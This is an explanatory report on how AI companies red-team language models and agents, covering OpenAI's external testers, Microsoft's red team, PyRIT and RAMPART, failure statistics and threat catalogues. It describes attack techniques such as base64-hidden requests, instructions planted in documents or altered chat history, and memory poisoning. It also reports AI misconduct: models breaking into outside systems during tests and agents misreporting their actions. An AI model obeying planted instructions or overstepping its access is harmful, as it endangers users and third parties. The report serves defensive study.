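For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited specialists as individuals, including Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Kenya. Shrivastava reports that OpenAI hired him a month before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. He tested GPT-3.5, and later GPT-4, for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims. He got the chatbot to list ways to kill a Nigerian, and OpenAI removed that response before the public could use the system. Gollo's experience shows that an outsider can bring about a specific fix, though removing one response does not prove that similar prompts stopped working.

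OpenAI's own document on GPT-4 lists "more than 50" outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and nuclear risk, which is consistent with Shrivastava's figure of about 50. They had access to early versions of the model and to versions with some of the planned safeguards. VentureBeat says there were more than 100 experts, but it probably confused GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a later model for which OpenAI did report that many.

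Nathan Labenz has given the most detailed account of this from the tester's side, in a thread on X in November 2023 and later on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Labenz, an entrepreneur whose video company was an early OpenAI customer, tested GPT-4 for about two months in 2022. The first version he used would help with almost anything. When he asked how he might slow down AI progress, it suggested assassinating people. OpenAI later gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, but he found the refusals easy to get around.

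Labenz also thought poorly of the project. He estimated that it had about 30 members at the time, that only half were active, and that most had little skill at writing prompts. OpenAI gave them little guidance and did not tell them what other safety work it was doing. He became worried enough to contact a board member, who he says had not yet tried GPT-4. He says OpenAI then dropped him for discussing the model with people outside the programme.

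He took a kinder view after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, when he saw that OpenAI had done much more to make it safe than he had known. His willingness to correct his own alarm makes his testimony more credible, but it is still one man's account of events in which he had a grievance. He was wrong at first because he could not see OpenAI's plans, even though the company had given him generous access to a version of the model with hardly any safeguards. A tester who knows only that the model is dangerous and the company seems unworried can easily conclude that nobody is working on the problem.

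*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) described the company's method a year after Labenz's thread. OpenAI first decides which risks matter most for a new model and recruits people who know those subjects. It then chooses which version they will test, gives them an interface and instructions, and asks for reports in a standard form. Its staff sort the results and turn some of them into automated tests for later models. Labenz had found this kind of instruction and feedback lacking in 2022.

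Testing an early version lets experts see what the model can do before any safeguards hide it, and gives OpenAI time to respond. But the company will keep changing the model, so some failures will disappear or new ones will appear before release. Results from a nearly finished version are more relevant, but any serious finding could delay the launch. OpenAI tests several versions where it can, which costs more and takes more of the experts' time.

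Ahmad and colleagues, who present external red teaming as one method among several, acknowledge other problems too. Testing can harm the testers, and a detailed report on a dangerous failure could help someone repeat it. Early access can also give the chosen experts an advantage over competitors in their fields. The paper is a good guide to what OpenAI intended, but accounts from testers like Labenz are better evidence of how they experienced the process.

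### The External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft has begun to make its arrangements with outsiders more permanent. On 27 July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance in Siva Kumar's post *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Through the Alliance, Microsoft funds research on AI safety and security at 18 university laboratories on six continents. It is also building a network of specialists who can join its red team's operations when a test requires knowledge of a particular language, region or kind of attack.

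The gifts are small. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) gives the same figure for the University of Washington. If all 18 laboratories received that much, the total would be $450,000. In the United States, $25,000 is not enough to pay a full-time researcher for a year.

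Microsoft says, however, that it does not want to direct the research toward its products, and it asks for no set results, so a professor may use the gift to study a competitor's model or to criticise Microsoft's. As announced, the gifts do not include access to unreleased models. That access is more likely to come through the specialist network, whose members will work on actual tests. Anyone who wants to see a Microsoft model before release will probably have to accept the company's terms.

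Microsoft paid for outside help before the Alliance. Over the preceding year it worked with ten general AI testing firms, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies whose experts can test its models.

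### Who chooses the critics

In nearly all these cases the company picked the outsiders, decided what they could see and paid them. It can leave out a researcher who has embarrassed it before, and a tester who hopes for another invitation has a reason to soften criticism. The choice can also be narrow without any bad intention. Emily Tseng and Sam Bowman are both well qualified, and both have ties to the industry. Tseng, whose laboratory received the gift in Washington, had just completed a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's safety work. Bowman, one of the leaders of the NYU group, has worked at Anthropic.

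OpenAI conceded part of this objection in its document on GPT-4. It wrote that its way of finding experts probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind, and that many of the experts it chose had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. Gollo was an exception. OpenAI also stated that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans to release the model, which protects the experts' reputations but gives them no say in the decision.

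Companies defend their choice of red teamers by pointing to the expertise the work requires. Microsoft argues that assessing many of the most dangerous failures takes deep knowledge of a subject, a language or a region, and a random volunteer could not assess a toxin recipe. Daniel Rohrer of Nvidia told Shrivastava in 2023 that the number of security professionals who knew how to trick AI systems was "vanishingly small". With so few candidates, some will inevitably have worked for the company or a rival. A tester with no ties to the industry might be more independent but find much less.

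They also point to confidentiality, because an unreleased model is a trade secret and an early version may give dangerous answers to anyone who asks. When OpenAI set up a network of outside testers in 2023, it warned applicants that projects would often involve non-disclosure agreements or remain confidential indefinitely, but said membership would not stop them from publishing their other research.

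Both replies justify selecting testers carefully before a release, but not letting the company alone select them or expecting a tester to stay silent about a failure long after the company has fixed it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing released models in good faith. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualifies for this protection. The proposal would weaken companies' control over their critics, although it would not give those critics access to unreleased models.

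Government institutes come closer to independent testing before release because they hire their own experts, but they still depend on the developer for access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The value of that pledge will depend on who appoints the evaluators and what they are allowed to publish.

At the 2023 DEF CON contest, companies let people they had not chosen test their models. Sven Cattell, who led the event, told Shrivastava that the companies were reluctant at first, largely because they feared for their reputations. They agreed once he assured them that the hackers would not know whose model they were attacking. More than 2,000 people then held nearly 17,000 conversations with eight models and found about 2,700 flaws, some as minor as a model contradicting itself. The contest gave the companies a large and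 varied group of testers, but none of them could tell the public which company's model had failed.

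## How a red-team operation runs, from request to report

In 2022, red-team projects at Microsoft and Google typically lasted six weeks to three months, staff at both companies told Tech Brew. After a product group submitted a system, the testers worked out who might be harmed and how, tried to cause that harm, and then discussed fixes with the people who had built the system. Operations still follow these steps, but software now does much of the repetitive work, and Microsoft wants product engineers to rerun some of the attacks.

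Bullwinkel and colleagues published the fullest account of such operations in January 2025. It draws on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, covering more than 100 products. Some of the products were bare models that customers reach through a cloud service. The others combined a model with further software, as in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, plug-ins and single features of larger applications. Since 2021 the team's operations have increasingly looked for safety failures. The paper draws eight lessons:

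1. Find out what a system can do and where people will use it.
2. Simple attacks often work, so an attacker may need no mathematics.
3. Red teaming and safety benchmarks do different jobs.
4. Automation lets a team cover more of the possible failures.
5. People remain essential.
6. Safety failures are common but hard to measure.
7. Language models make old security problems worse and add new ones.
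8. Nobody will ever finish the work of securing AI systems.

Most of this experience was recent when the paper appeared. The team ran 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, which cited the company's transparency report. If those were spread evenly over the year, about 56 of the 80-odd operations took place in the last ten months the paper covers.

### Choosing a target

Neither Microsoft nor Google would tell Tech Brew what share of projects went to a red team, or how they chose those projects. Siva Kumar said only that an AI Red Team Board, made up of executives from different parts of Microsoft, governed his team. Such a board can make a reluctant product group cooperate, but it may also include executives responsible for the products being tested.

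Microsoft says its central evaluators test the more capable general-purpose models, generative AI, and anything that meets the company's definition of a "Sensitive Use". In the year to June 2026, the company carried out more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses, over 30 per cent of which involved AI agents.

The red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, or about two new ones each week. If each still took as long as in 2022, the team would have 12 to 25 under way at any time. Unless the staff has grown a great deal, many operations are probably shorter now.

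Once the team has a target, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise it to start with the harm that could follow and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. The team has to know what the model can do. For example, an attacker can hide a forbidden request in base64, an encoding that makes text look like a random string of characters. A large model may decode the string and carry out the request, but a small one may be unable to decode it, so testing the small one this way wastes time. When Bullwinkel's team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier for an attacker to get it to break its rules.

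Where a model is used can matter more than the model itself. A language model that invents details does no harm when writing a short story but could endanger a patient when summarizing medical records.

A benchmark cannot settle what to test, because it covers only harms that somebody has already defined. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate this with an operation that tested a model's ability to persuade. The red team got a leading language model to accept the role of a scammer and connected it to speech software so that it could speak with a victim. This showed that someone could build an automated scammer from available parts. The paper doesn't report any trial on volunteers, so it doesn't show how many people would fall for the scam. Partner teams at Microsoft run the standard benchmarks, and a new harm found by the red team can become the subject of a later benchmark.

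### Writing the threat model

Microsoft's red team describes every attack or accidental failure by the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness that makes the failure possible, and the impact. The team calls the methods "tactics, techniques and procedures", a phrase from ordinary computer security. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as gaining entry. A technique is a way of completing that stage, and the procedure is the steps someone else would need to repeat it.

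The actor can be a user with no hostile intent, such as a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. The impact is then the reply's effect on that person. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to someone who worked to obtain it, but they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker.

One of the paper's five case studies concerned an application that used generative AI to process videos. Its threat model looks like this:

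| Heading | The video-processing case |
|---|---|
| System | An application that processes videos with generative AI |
| Actor | A hostile user |
| Methods | Survey the services behind the application, then submit a specially made video file |
| Weakness | An outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video |
| Impact | The attacker gains privileges inside the system |

The old version of FFmpeg allowed "server-side request forgery", in which an outsider gets a company's server to send requests for them. Other machines on the company's network may accept these requests because they come from a trusted server. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment where it could not reach the network. The isolation should also limit the damage if someone finds another flaw in FFmpeg.

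This weakness did not involve the AI model. A team that only typed prompts into the application would never have found it, but any engineer who kept a list of outdated components could have. The case is good evidence that AI products share the faults of ordinary software, but weak evidence that finding those faults takes a specialised AI red team.

Threat models have become more complicated since companies began to sell agents. Microsoft's newer method covers an agent that misuses a tool, gains permissions it should not have, or interferes with another agent. It also covers "memory poisoning", in which an attacker makes a system remember something false and act on it later. More than 3,000 Microsoft engineers attended workshops on the method, so the people who build a product can now draft part of its threat model before the red team arrives.

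### Probing by hand

Testers usually begin by experimenting. Anne Peckham, who managed Google's ProFair programme, told Tech Brew that her team sometimes tested together in live sessions. One tester would report a worrying result and ask the others to try it another way. To test an image classifier, the team might check whether it worked equally well on different skin tones, using data collected for the purpose.

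Microsoft divided the work by speciality. Siva Kumar said that one member might look for flaws in the open-source software a product was built on. A specialist in adversarial machine learning would check whether the model leaked private information, or whether an outsider could copy it or reconstruct its training data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often worked as well as the mathematical attacks in research papers, and sometimes better. In one operation, a model that accepted text and images usually refused illegal requests when testers typed them, but often complied when they put the same kind of request in an image as text. They also cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a detector of fraudulent sites. The fraudsters had used tricks such as cropping a picture or stretching a logo.

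Simple steps can add up to a serious attack. In another operation, the team first used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of internal functions. It then planted instructions in material the model would read, got the model to write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract private user data. The testers wrote all the prompts by hand. A filter for offensive language would not have stopped the attack, because none of the steps required such language.

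In *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, Daniels and Muneer (2026), consultants at the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, describe a similar mixture of old and new flaws in a bank's chatbot, which was tested before its launch. Through an exposed part of the application, the testers took control of the database server using SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database treats an outsider's text as a command. They also found that the application accepted the chat history sent back from the user's side without verifying it. By altering that history, they could give the model false instructions, and it made unauthorised changes to accounts. Mandiant sells such tests and chose its example, but the account is support from outside Microsoft for Microsoft's lesson about old flaws.

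Some attacks can succeed even if the model behaves perfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research by Weiss and colleagues, who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of the pieces in which they were sent. The companies could stop this only by changing how they transmitted the replies.

### What automation does well

A team testing by hand quickly runs out of time. If it tests ten kinds of harm with 20 attack methods in text, images and audio, and repeats every combination 50 times, it has to make 30,000 attempts for one product.

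In 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool to automate attacks on older kinds of machine learning, but it did not suit generative models. In 2022, the red team began writing small scripts for the new systems, and these scripts grew into PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT as open source.

To use PyRIT, a tester supplies a goal and some starting prompts, which a language model can vary. PyRIT sends a prompt to the target, and a separate program scores the reply. A single-turn attack ends there, but in a multi-turn attack PyRIT uses the score to choose the next message and continues the conversation. It stores everything, so the tester can later read the exchanges that came closest to success. Multi-turn attacks take more computing time than single-turn ones but are more like what a real attacker would do.

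In one exercise on a copilot, Microsoft's team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft chose this example itself, however, and does not say how many serious failures the prompts exposed. A single new idea from a person may reveal more than thousands of prompts that vary the same idea.

The tool has grown since, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* page now lists a scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand, and a framework for programmers. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, by a Microsoft employee writing as vsriramdas (2026), counts more than 53 sets of hostile prompts and more than 70 "converters", which rewrite a prompt in another form such as an encoding. It also warns that PyRIT supplies building blocks that a team still has to assemble.

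Microsoft also sells some of this automation to customers as the AI Red Teaming Agent. When it launched the product, Microsoft (2025) argued that expert red teaming takes so much time that it can delay a company's adoption of AI. Later that year Microsoft extended the product from models to agents.

Other developers want to automate the setup as well. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents an agent available through software from the company Dreadnode. A tester describes a goal in plain language, and the agent assembles the attacks, runs them and writes the report. According to the paper's subtitle, this cuts the work "From Weeks to Hours", which Microsoft had also claimed for PyRIT two years earlier. Both claims could be true, since PyRIT speeds up the sending and scoring of prompts, while the newer agent also does the programming that comes before. But the product's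 own developers wrote the paper, so a buyer should want someone else to repeat the comparison.

Agents are harder to test automatically than chatbots. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* found that PyRIT tests behaviour that passes through the model, but does not itself run agents or check whether the surrounding system enforces its limits. A tester who reads only the replies would misjudge an agent that claims to have deleted a customer's file when it lacks permission to delete anything, or one that refuses after the deletion has gone through.

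### Scoring the results

Security failures are often simple to score. The tester either reached a private file, for example, or did not, and another engineer can usually repeat the steps. Safety failures are harder to score. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, the team may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would have the same effect. People can also disagree about whether the reply was harmful, so the company needs a detailed policy for judging it.

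To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team wrote prompts that mentioned people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their sex. The team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people in them by hand. Fifty images are enough to detect a strong stereotype. If the generator showed secretaries as women half the time, a set of 50 would usually include about 18 to 32 women, so 48 would be a clear sign of bias but 29 would not. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the images but give no totals, so a reader cannot tell how biased the generator was.

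Labelling thousands of replies by hand is impractical, so PyRIT can pass them to a classifier or to a second language model that acts as a judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that language models answer simple questions well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but work less reliably in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team has relied on human experts. In its 2026 report, Microsoft says its own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming measures and in the use of AI judges, which can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

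Testing across languages and cultures is also difficult to automate. The team tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft had done the later stages of training, including safety training, only in English, yet the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The result is encouraging for widely written languages, but the team says it does not know whether it holds for languages with less training text. Finding out would take more than translating a list of English insults, because what counts as dangerous or offensive depends on a country's politics and customs.

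Conversations with distressed users may need the most human judgement. The red team has played users who were grieving or intended to harm themselves. It is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harm to the user. People have to make these decisions because software has no good way to do so, but software can then help apply them.

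### How many tries are enough

A single refusal from a generative model proves very little. If an attack works with probability p on each try, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it work at least once is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and n at 100, P is 63 per cent. A tester who makes 100 attempts will miss a one-in-100 failure more than a third of the time. Rarer failures need far more attempts:

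| True rate of failure | Chance of seeing it in 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 29,956 |

A team can use the same formula to interpret a clean result. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, 300 tries would produce no failures only about 5 per cent of the time. A team that sees no failures in 300 tries can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. This upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of tries, so a team needs about 30,000 clean tries to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. At that rate, a product receiving a million such requests a month would still fail about 100 times a month.

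These figures hold only if the probability of failure stays the same from one try to the next, no try affects another, the test prompts resemble what users will send, and the scorer recognises every failure. If the scorer recognises only four in five, 300 apparently clean tries put the upper limit at about 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

False alarms are a bigger nuisance. In 30,000 tries, a one-in-10,000 failure should appear about three times. A scorer that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies will produce about 300 false alarms, and a person has to read every flagged reply to find the three real failures. Automation therefore moves some of the human work from writing prompts to checking results.

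Real attackers break the first three assumptions on purpose. Suppose a forbidden request can be worded 100 ways and only one works, but it works every time. A tester who picks wordings at random will measure a success rate of 1 per cent. An attacker will keep changing the words until he finds the one that works, then use it every time. He may also post it on a forum, giving everyone who reads the post a success rate of 100 per cent. Repeating a single prompt 300 times tests only that wording and leaves the other 99 untested.

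An adaptive tool such as PyRIT imitates an attacker by basing each new message on the last reply. This makes it better at finding failures, but its success rate does not show how often ordinary users will encounter them. To measure that, a team has to test typical use separately from its search for the worst case.

### Reporting, repairing and testing again

Microsoft's red team reports weaknesses but leaves repairs to the product teams, which Bullwinkel and colleagues say have the resources to make them. The red team therefore has to persuade people outside it that a failure is real. Its report should include a written procedure, because an engineer who can reproduce the failure has less reason to doubt it. Microsoft also has a shared scale, called a "bug bar", that sorts AI failures by category and severity, though builders and testers can still disagree about where a failure falls on it.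 A severe finding may then go to whoever can delay the launch.

At Google in 2022, Peckham's team worked on repairs with the group that had submitted the product. They might add training data that better represented the people the system had failed, or give users clearer controls. They might also write a model card, a document that explains what a model is for and how the company tested it. A model card takes much less work than retraining, but it doesn't change the model's behavior, so it helps only if users read it and act on it.

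Red teams find some problems too late to fix them easily. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) says that the most expensive safety failures nearly always begin with a design decision that nobody questioned early enough. A product group might give an agent access to a tool without thinking through how that could go wrong. By the time a red team discovers the problem, the group has built most of the system and may have to redesign it. The red team's report would understandably be unwelcome, even if everyone agreed it was correct. With Clarity, one of two free tools that Microsoft released with the post, engineers answer questions about their assumptions before they start to write code.

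The other tool, RAMPART, turns a red team's findings into tests that run whenever engineers change the product. It uses PyRIT's attacks and focuses on instructions hidden in documents, emails and other material that an agent reads. It also checks which tools the agent used and what happened as a result, so it relies less on what the agent says. Product engineers write and run the tests, and treat a failure like any other bug. Previously, they waited for the red team to return, and a later update could reintroduce a vulnerability without anyone noticing.

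A retest has to cover more than the original prompt, because engineers can block one wording and leave similar ones working. In CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*, Siva Kumar said Microsoft had used RAMPART to reproduce reported flaws, find variants, and test the repairs against them. He said this cut a week of manual work to hours. That figure comes from the head of the team that makes the tool, and it applies to handling a known flaw, which is easier to automate than finding a new one.

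RAMPART can repeat a test and require, in Microsoft's example, that an action be safe in at least 80 per cent of runs. This is better than testing once, but engineers need to choose the number of runs and the threshold carefully. An agent that is safe 70 per cent of the time will pass that test 38 per cent of the time with ten runs, but only about 2 per cent of the time with 100. Even an agent whose true rate is 80 per cent would give an attacker an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. That might be tolerable if a failure means a clumsy reply, but it would be reckless for an agent that can transfer money.

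Letting engineers write tests for their own product is also risky, because they may choose easy tests or prepare only for attacks they already know. Microsoft presents RAMPART as an addition to dedicated red teaming, so the red team's job is to supply attacks the engineers have not thought of.

Microsoft's developers put the Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "break-fix cycle". More than one round is necessary partly because a repair can introduce a new fault. But no number of rounds makes a model permanently safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will make the model produce it. They therefore advise engineers to assume that a model exposed to untrusted text may produce anything, including any private information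 it has been given.

The practical goal is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. If a thief expects to steal $500 but would have to spend $2,000 worth of time finding a prompt that works, he will probably try something else. But if a thousand thieves share that prompt, it costs each of them $2, and the company has to find and block it quickly to make the attack expensive again.

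## What separates security specialists from model developers

A security specialist who reports a bug usually expects engineers to eliminate it. When Microsoft's engineers replaced the outdated copy of FFmpeg in the video application, they could confirm the fix by trying the old attack again. Model developers can seldom promise to eliminate a failure, because in most cases a language model gives a harmful reply to some share of the requests that might produce one. Retraining can shrink that share but rarely brings it to zero, and it may cause failures elsewhere. The two professions can therefore agree on the facts about a failure and still disagree about how serious it is, who should fix it and whether the fix worked.

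### Bugs and tendencies

Security work on ordinary software depends on flaws that stay the same until someone changes the code. A researcher who finds one can register it in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, where it gets its own number, and a standard formula rates its severity out of ten. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of CVE-2020-0674, a flaw in Internet Explorer that let an attacker run code on someone else's computer and scored 7.5. Because each flaw has a number and a score, every company knows which one the others are talking about, and can check whether it has the affected version and install the patch.

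In July 2001, the Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software through an error in a single line of code. The following January, the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired its developers with security experts to fix all known security bugs. The resulting rules, the Security Development Lifecycle, became standard in much of the industry. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Windows Vista had 45 per cent fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP. Vista differed from XP in many other ways, so the rules may not account for the whole difference, but they did give developers and security experts a common list of bugs to work through.

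Security specialists and model developers tend to judge the same failure rate differently. Suppose a chatbot reveals another customer's address in one attempt out of 1,000. A developer who has spent years reducing error rates may think 0.1 per cent is a good result. A security specialist will imagine a script that makes 1,000 attempts an hour and steals about one address an hour. Neither is wrong, because the developer is thinking of ordinary customers and the specialist is thinking of a thief. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was unclear how to score weaknesses in models.

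Security ratings are also less exact than a score of 7.5 suggests. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that boards ask how much harm a security measure will prevent, and that his field finds the question very hard to answer. Model developers at least have a failure rate, though they may disagree about it.

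The word "fixed" is harder to apply to a model than to ordinary software. A patch usually changes a few lines of code, while retraining adjusts numbers that the model uses for many tasks, so it can alter answers the developer did not mean to change. Siva Kumar and colleagues did not see how a company could verify that a repaired model worked as well as the old one and no longer had the weakness. They pointed to research showing that an attack built for one model often works on another, which suggests that a retrained model may still have the old model's weaknesses. If 50 of 500 hostile prompts worked before retraining and only two work afterwards, the developer has made progress. But if 30 of 500 newly written prompts work on the retrained model, it has mostly learned to handle the first set.

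Switching a model off is sometimes the only quick remedy. Microsoft did this in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that users had taught to post abuse. A company can't do the same with a model that runs on its customers' devices.

OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026 shows how model developers and security specialists may describe a repair differently. During internal tests, OpenAI models had broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that attempts to compromise infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer when it ran the models with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk also depends on how often the behaviour occurred before. If it had occurred in one run out of five, a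 hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten cases in 5,000 runs. A security specialist would not call the problem fixed when each of those ten could harm another company.

It is also less clear who should make the repair. If a bank's assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an email and sends money to a thief, the model's developers could train it to ignore such instructions, the product group could remove its ability to send money, or the security staff could add a filter. Any of these might help, so each group can reasonably suggest that another group's repair would be cheaper.

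Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations for Microsoft's AI Red Team, told Microsoft Research that her team is an "indicator light", not the mechanic. She said the repairs are made by product developers and by platform security staff who build protections for many products at once. Those two groups still have to decide which of them will make a given repair.

### What 28 organisations told Microsoft

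Siva Kumar and seven Microsoft colleagues had looked for these gaps in other organisations. They visited 28, of which 18 had more than 1,000 employees. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity firms, and the rest included hospitals, banks and a food processor. At each, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, although at some organisations one person did both jobs.

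All 28 organisations surveyed said that the security of AI mattered to their business. Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, apparently because it includes three government organisations that had not answered properly. Both figures are close to 90 per cent, so this is probably the Microsoft survey behind the claim that almost 90 per cent of organisations could not secure their machine learning systems, though 28 organisations are a small sample for such a broad claim.

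A security analyst worried most about attacks that were already happening, such as malware and fraudulent emails aimed at particular employees, and said that an attack on a model "looks futuristic". A machine learning engineer took some failure for granted, saying, "I don't expect any system to be immune from spoofing". To judge how serious failures could be, the engineer asked for confidence levels, expected performance and the worst possible outcome.

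Many analysts also assumed that popular toolkits for building models, such as Google's TensorFlow, were already secure against these attacks, as they would expect of an ordinary software library from a large company. Only two of the organisations built their systems from scratch, while ten rented machine learning as a service. One respondent expected the supplier to provide robust models. Companies, as well as departments, could therefore each assume that another was responsible for a weakness.

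Ten respondents said the attack that would hurt them most was poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Only two chose altered inputs like the doctored photograph of a dog. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that respondents chose poisoning because they remembered Tay. The published answers add up to 29, but each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack, so at least one count must be wrong.

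The study has larger limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It included no start-ups and few organisations outside the United States and Europe, and a large share of its sample came from fields where security was already a concern. It also left out failures that happen without an attacker. The researchers interviewed both professions but counted answers by organisation, so readers can't tell how often a developer and a security officer at the same company disagreed.

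*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a user study inspired partly by the Microsoft interviews, cites a similar finding by Boenisch and colleagues. Their study of 72 participants concluded that practitioners knew little about security and privacy threats because they put functionality first. The Microsoft interviews are now mainly of historical interest, since they took place before ChatGPT drew wide attention to attacks on models.

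### A catalogue for security analysts

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted to list attacks on models where security staff already looked. Many analysts used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, with ideas for detecting each one, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which arranges attacks on machine learning in the same format. Eleven other organisations took part, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch.

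In *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft described protecting machine learning systems as "an infosec problem", short for information security, and said it had written the matrix mainly for security analysts. The matrix followed the layout of ATT&CK, which was already familiar, so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cited a survey from the same month in which more than 80 per cent of companies used ATT&CK.

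The format also suited the attacks Microsoft had seen. Attackers combined ordinary methods such as phishing with methods specific to machine learning, much as the company's own red team did in the cloud operation. For example, they might steal a copy of a model to work out how to evade the original. An analyst who already watched for phishing could see where the unfamiliar steps occurred in an attack.

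Mikel Rodriguez, then at MITRE and later at DeepMind, argued that a red team should work from real incidents, because people who try to imagine every possible weakness will "never get anywhere". His colleague Charles Clancy said people often overstated the risks of AI, and repeated the power industry's saying that the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries are squirrels. Analysts who thought attacks on models were futuristic probably found this more persuasive than another warning.

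Microsoft published separate documents that each profession could use. Model developers had guidance on threat modelling, incident responders had the bug bar, and engineers and policymakers had a classification of failures. Nothing required developers and security analysts to read the same document.

A catalogue of attackers' methods also has no obvious place for failures that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot giving a grieving person bad advice. This mattered less in 2020, when few members of the public talked to language models. Microsoft's red team later adopted a broader description of failures, in which the actor can be an innocent user. MITRE also later expanded the matrix into a catalogue called ATLAS.

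### The cheapest attack that works

In July 2022, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a conference centre in Germany, to discuss the security of machine learning. Participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". Academics had spent years on attacks that calculate gradients, but practitioners did not seem to consider these attacks a problem.

The remark led to a paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which tried to find out whether the practitioners were right. Its six authors included university researchers, staff at Meta and the security company Norton, and Hyrum Anderson, who had described Microsoft's cloud operation the year before and by then worked at the security company Robust Intelligence.

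The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no evidence of an incident involving gradients. A security company then gave them data from its detector of fraudulent websites, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The smaller set that the researchers examined in detail used old tricks, such as the cropped pictures and stretched logos that Bullwinkel and colleagues later cited.

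This evidence has a gap, because the researchers saw only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. A page designed with gradients might have fooled the detector so completely that nobody reviewed it. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question about real attackers in their conference slides with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Many academic attacks assume that the attacker can keep asking a single model for its answer. Facebook's spam detector made this difficult. It had several layers that mixed machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers blocked attackers who tried many messages. The system also delayed its response, so a spammer could not easily learn what any one model had concluded. To get past the detector, a spammer had to beat every layer.

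In a 2021 contest, teams had to get fraudulent pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who wanted to start quickly might have preferred the third-placed team's attack.

Researchers rarely considered this kind of trade-off. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among 1,549 presented at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. To decide whether to pay for a defence, a security manager with a fixed budget needs to know both that an attack works and that it takes little enough money and effort for someone to try.

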